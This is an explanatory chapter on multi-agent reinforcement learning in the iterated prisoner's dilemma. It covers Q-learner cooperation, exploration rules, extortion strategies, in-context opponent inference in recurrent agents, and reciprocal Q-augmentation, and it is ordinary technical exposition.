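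## What happens when the other agent is adapting too?

Most of the unfamiliar agents discussed so far have had fixed policies, and the argument for replacing an opponent model with a summary of past play rests on that assumption. A fixed policy can still react to events. Tit-for-tat, for example, responds to every move its opponent makes, but its rule for responding never changes. A second learner revises its rule according to its rewards, which depend on what the first learner does, so collecting fresh data does not make the assumption hold.

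### Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) trained Q-learners to play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against either tit-for-tat or another Q-learner. Some learners stored their action values in a lookup table with an entry for each combination of recent moves, and others used recurrent networks. The learners also differed in how much history they received and how long they explored.

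Every learner came to play optimally against tit-for-tat. With the payoffs used earlier (3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator) and $\gamma = 0.95$, cooperating forever is worth $3/0.05 = 60$. Defecting once, accepting the retaliation and then cooperating again is worth $5 + 0 + 0.95^2 \times 60 = 59.15$. The difference is small, but tit-for-tat is a fixed strategy, so the difference stays the same however long the learner takes to find it.

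Against another learner, defecting can become better than cooperating. If the other player retaliates with probability $r$ instead of always, defecting once is worth $62 - 2.85r$, which beats cooperation whenever $r$ is below about 0.7. A partner that is still exploring may well retaliate less often than that, which teaches the first learner to defect. The partner then learns from those defections.

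In *Mixed Memory Q-Learner* (Dollbo, 2021), all the learners struggled against each other. Those with longer histories, lookup tables and longer exploration did best. Dollbo calls the advantage of a three-move history over a shorter one marginal, and adds that pairs with a one-move history cooperated more. When two learners explored for longer, they had fewer runs of mutual defection but also fewer runs of mutual cooperation, and their average payoff fell. Longer exploration seems mainly to have protected learners from exploitation.

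The recurrent learners therefore had no advantage in this game, even though they could in principle remember more. Vassiliades, Cleanthous and Christodoulou (2011), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, cite the result as a reason to prefer tables, which were faster and performed better. But the networks were simple, without the gates of a GRU or LSTM, and a table is hard to outperform when there are only a few possible recent histories.

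### Cooperation between learners with no memory

Two Q-learners can also end up cooperating without any information about each other. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*, Waltman and Kaymak (2006) report that Sandholm and Crites's memoryless learners always learned to defect, but prove that such learners don't have to.

They consider learners with a learning rate of 1, so the value of each action is simply the last payoff it earned. The learners use Boltzmann exploration, which picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, and the temperature $T$ is close to zero. Let $R$ be the payoff for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection and $S$ for cooperating alone. Mutual cooperation breaks down when one player tries defecting, which happens with probability of about $e^{-(R-P)/T}$. Mutual defection ends only when both try cooperating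 in the same round, with probability of about $e^{-2(P-S)/T}$. The pair settles on cooperation if leaving it is the rarer event:

$$R - P > 2(P - S)$$

With payoffs of 3, 1 and 0, the two sides are equal, and the theory predicts mutual cooperation a third of the time. If the learners instead explore by choosing at random with a small probability $\epsilon$, leaving mutual cooperation takes one random choice and leaving mutual defection takes two, so they end up defecting regardless of the payoffs.

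Simulations gave similar results. The payoffs were 9 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 10 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. After 500,000 rounds, all 50 pairs with Boltzmann exploration were cooperating, but none of the 50 pairs with $\epsilon$-greedy exploration were. When Waltman and Kaymak lowered the learning rate to 0.05, 48 of 50 pairs cooperated with each exploration rule. So the fact that a pair cooperates is poor evidence that either learner has modelled the other.

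Learners that remember the previous round can reach more robust cooperation. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2023) proves that they can converge to a strategy called Pavlov, and reports similar behaviour in deep Q-learning. Pavlov repeats its last move unless it received one of the two lowest payoffs. If one of two Pavlov players defects once, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

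### How to extort an agent that adapts

An agent that adapts to its opponent can be led by it. In extortion, one player rewards the other for cooperating but keeps most of the gains, so the other player's best response is to accept an unequal share. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player of the iterated prisoner's dilemma can enforce such a split using only the moves of the previous round. If $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the long-run average payoffs of the extorter and its opponent, the strategy guarantees

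$$s_X - P = \chi\,(s_Y - P)$$

for a chosen factor $\chi$ greater than 1.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, study extortion between recurrent agents. In their version of the game, mutual cooperation pays each player 1 and mutual defection pays 0. A lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator −1. With these payoffs, the following strategy enforces $\chi = 3$:

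| Previous round | Probability that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0.3 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the opponent always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in five rounds out of seven and averages 1.29 per round, while the opponent averages 0.43. If the opponent always defects, both players end up defecting and earn 0. An opponent that maximises its own reward therefore cooperates, even though it earns less than half of what it would from mutual cooperation.

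Extortion works only on an opponent that responds to incentives. Two players that follow the table without adapting get stuck in mutual defection.

### From best response to cooperation

Weis and colleagues trained GRU agents with 128-component hidden states on games of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy, with no label to show which it was facing. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. All five were drawn at random between 0 and 1.

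The right response depends on how strongly the opponent reacts. Suppose, to simplify, that a fixed opponent cooperates with probability $p$ after the learner cooperates and $q$ after it defects. With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers the learner's payoff by 1 in the current round, and the opponent's cooperation always raises it by 2. In a long game, cooperating therefore increases the learner's total payoff only if $2(p-q) > 1$. When $p$ and $q$ are random, this holds for one opponent in eight, so an agent that identifies its opponent should usually defect.

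The researchers then took the path to cooperation apart:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed strategies. Within a single game, it inferred which kind of strategy it faced and moved to the best response. This adaptation took place in the hidden state, with no change in the weights.
2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, taking the larger share of the reward by exploiting its tendency to adapt.
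3. They trained two of these extorters against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative during a game, and the weight updates then reinforced the cooperation.

When agents trained on the full mixture from the start, these pressures acted together, and the learning agents ended up cooperating with each other. Early in training, they tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more as the game went on. Against fixed strategies that did not resemble tit-for-tat, they mostly defected.

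The account builds on earlier work by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, in which some agents learned quickly and naively while others learned slowly and anticipated the fast agents' learning. Here one network does both, because its hidden state adapts within a game and its weights adapt across games to exploit other agents' within-game adaptation.

### Two ways to remove the cooperation

In one ablation, Weis and colleagues told each agent what kind of opponent it faced. For a fixed strategy, the agent received the strategy's probabilities at the start of the game, and for another learner it received a vector of zeros. The opponents were the same as before, but the learners now ended in mutual defection. With this information, an agent can play the best response to a fixed strategy immediately and learn a separate policy for other learners. It no longer has to adapt during a game, so an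 opponent has less to exploit.

Here each agent would do better if neither had the label. This is unusual in opponent modelling, where better information about the other agent normally helps or at least does no harm.

The label may also matter because, without it, habits that an agent learns with reciprocating fixed strategies can carry over to its games with other learners. This might encourage cooperation even without extortion. The ablation does not separate this effect from that of extortion, but the second and third steps show directly that extortion can arise and can turn into cooperation.

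In the other ablation, the agents trained only against another learner and again ended in mutual defection. They didn't face varied opponents, so they had little reason to learn to infer an opponent's strategy from its moves. The test isolates the effect of opponent variety less well for one of the two learning algorithms, because Weis and colleagues also had to pretrain it on sequences of random moves instead of games between fixed strategies.

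### The planning agent and the actor-critic agent

Both algorithms cooperated in the full mixture, but they differ in ways that matter for implicit modelling. The first, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains the GRU to predict the next observation, action and reward. Since the observation contains both players' last moves, the network learns to predict its opponent, which makes the modelling explicit. To estimate an action's value, PPI simulates the next 15 rounds with its own predictions. It then chooses actions with probability

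$$\pi(a \mid \tau_t) \;\propto\; p(a \mid \tau_t)\, e^{\beta \hat{Q}(\tau_t,a)}$$

where $\tau_t$ is the history, $p$ is the network's prediction of its own next action and $\hat{Q}$ is the simulated value. With $\beta = 0.01$, each improvement is gentle. If the network considers both actions equally likely and cooperation is worth 10 more over the simulated rounds, the probability of cooperating rises only from 0.5 to about 0.525.

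Training runs in 30 phases. In each phase, the network restarts from random weights and learns from whole games, including those from all earlier phases. PPI therefore never loads a hidden state produced by older weights, but its old games still reflect how the other learner used to behave.

The second algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is the implicit one, because it trains the GRU through the policy and value losses, with no target that describes the opponent. Its results were less stable than the first algorithm's. When Weis and colleagues trained two A2C extorters against each other, they first moved towards cooperation, but some of the five runs later fell back into mutual defection.

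A2C was also better at exploiting a frozen opponent. Its extorter received an average reward of about 1.25, while PPI's averaged about 0.9, less than the 1 it would have received from mutual cooperation. Each extorter faced an opponent trained with the same algorithm as itself, so PPI's opponent may have been harder to exploit. The A2C extorter behaved irregularly, which suggests a more complicated adversarial strategy than consistently demanding an unequal share.

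Neither algorithm is a recurrent Q-network that learns from a replay buffer. Such a network might learn the same responses, but it would have errors from stale hidden states and outdated opponents in addition to the instability that A2C already showed.

### Adding the other player's interests to the action values

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* builds reciprocity into the action values instead of relying on training to produce it. Its explicit opponent model predicts a response $\hat{u}(a)$ to each action $a$ the agent might take. The model trains on fragments from a replay buffer, and its hidden state is set to zero at the start of each fragment.

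The agent never sees the other player's reward. It estimates that reward by swapping the two players' actions in its own value function, as if it were in the other player's position:

$$Q^{C}(s,a,u) = Q(s,a,u) + \alpha\, Q(s,\hat{u}(a),a)$$

Here $u$ is the other player's action, and $\alpha$ sets how much the other player's interests count. The method (RQA) also learns a defecting policy by replacing the plus sign with a minus sign.

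In these experiments, the prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In a single round with $\alpha = 1$, the agent adds the other player's payoff to its own. If it predicts that the other player will cooperate whatever it does, the totals are 6 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If it predicts defection, the totals are 4 and 2. The agent cooperates in both cases, so it is easy to exploit. Against a learner trained with PPO, an agent with only the cooperative policy averaged 0.7 and PPO averaged 3.7.

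In the full method, the agent checks for exploitation after each move by calculating how much less value the other player's action brought than a cooperative player's would have. It adds these differences to a running total that cannot fall below zero. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a set number of steps, clears the total and returns to cooperation. The table shows the two players' combined reward. In the "frozen" column, the RQA agent had finished training beforehand, and in the last column it learned while playing.

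| Game | Best possible | PPO with PPO | PPO with frozen RQA | PPO with learning RQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting together but lose out if they hunt alone. In the traveller's dilemma, each names a number from 2 to 10, and the player who names the lower one gets a bonus at the other's expense. PPO defected when it trained with a copy of itself, but it learned to cooperate with a partner that punished defection and then forgave it. In all three games, RQA reached the best combined reward when it played with a copy of itself, even when the two players had different payoffs.

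The results were weaker in CleanUp-Lite, a small grid game in which apples grow only if someone does the unrewarded work of cleaning a river. Two PPO agents earned a combined average of 14, compared with 18 for PPO paired with the purely cooperative agent and 16 for PPO paired with the switching agent. These averages come from five runs with overlapping ranges, so the ranking is uncertain. The switching agent attempted about twice as many "zaps" as the cooperative agent. A zap puts the other player out of action for several rounds, during which it cannot clean, so punishment hurts both players.

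### What responsiveness gains and what it risks

An agent that adapts within a game does better against most fixed strategies than one that cannot tell them apart, but a strategic opponent can choose its moves to influence how the agent adapts. An extortionate opponent uses this influence to take an unequal share of the payoff, while RQA uses a similar influence to teach PPO to cooperate.

The risk is greatest for an agent whose weights no longer change. Its hidden state still responds to each opponent, but the agent cannot learn that a particular response is lowering its reward. The frozen agent in Weis and colleagues' experiments was in this position, and a deployed agent would be too if others could practise against it.

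Making the agent less responsive is a crude defence because it also gives up the gains against fixed strategies. Committing to reciprocity works better. In a long game, tit-for-tat ends up with about the same payoff as its opponent, while the extorter in the example always earns three times as much as its opponent. When the two play each other, both must therefore average 0. The extorter would earn 1 by cooperating, so an extorter that learns has a reason to stop extorting. RQA's temporary punishment applies similar pressure, but its threshold and punishment length must suit the game.

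The path from extortion to cooperation also depends on features of the prisoner's dilemma. Both players can gain by cooperating, whereas in a zero-sum game such as two-player poker, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so mutual pressure can't lead to cooperation. The players also see each other's moves, so they can tell at once who defected. But in CleanUp-Lite, a player may be away from the river because it is selfish or because it is dividing the work efficiently. With more than two players, punishing one defector can also hurt those who cooperated, which is one reason RQA's experiments are limited to two players.

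Even within the prisoner's dilemma, whether agents cooperate can depend on the setup. Waltman and Kaymak turned cooperation into defection by changing the exploration rule, the learning rate or the payoffs. Weis and colleagues used one set of payoffs and games of exactly 100 rounds, which they considered long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A network that learned to count the rounds could defect in the last one without retaliation. Its opponent would then have a reason to defect one round earlier, and cooperation could break down in earlier and earlier rounds.

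Weis and colleagues suggest that varied opponents could also lead much larger models to cooperate, since those models already adapt to what they have just observed. Their experiments support the mechanism in small GRUs that choose between two actions, but they did not test it in games with hidden moves, many players or less obvious ways to cooperate.
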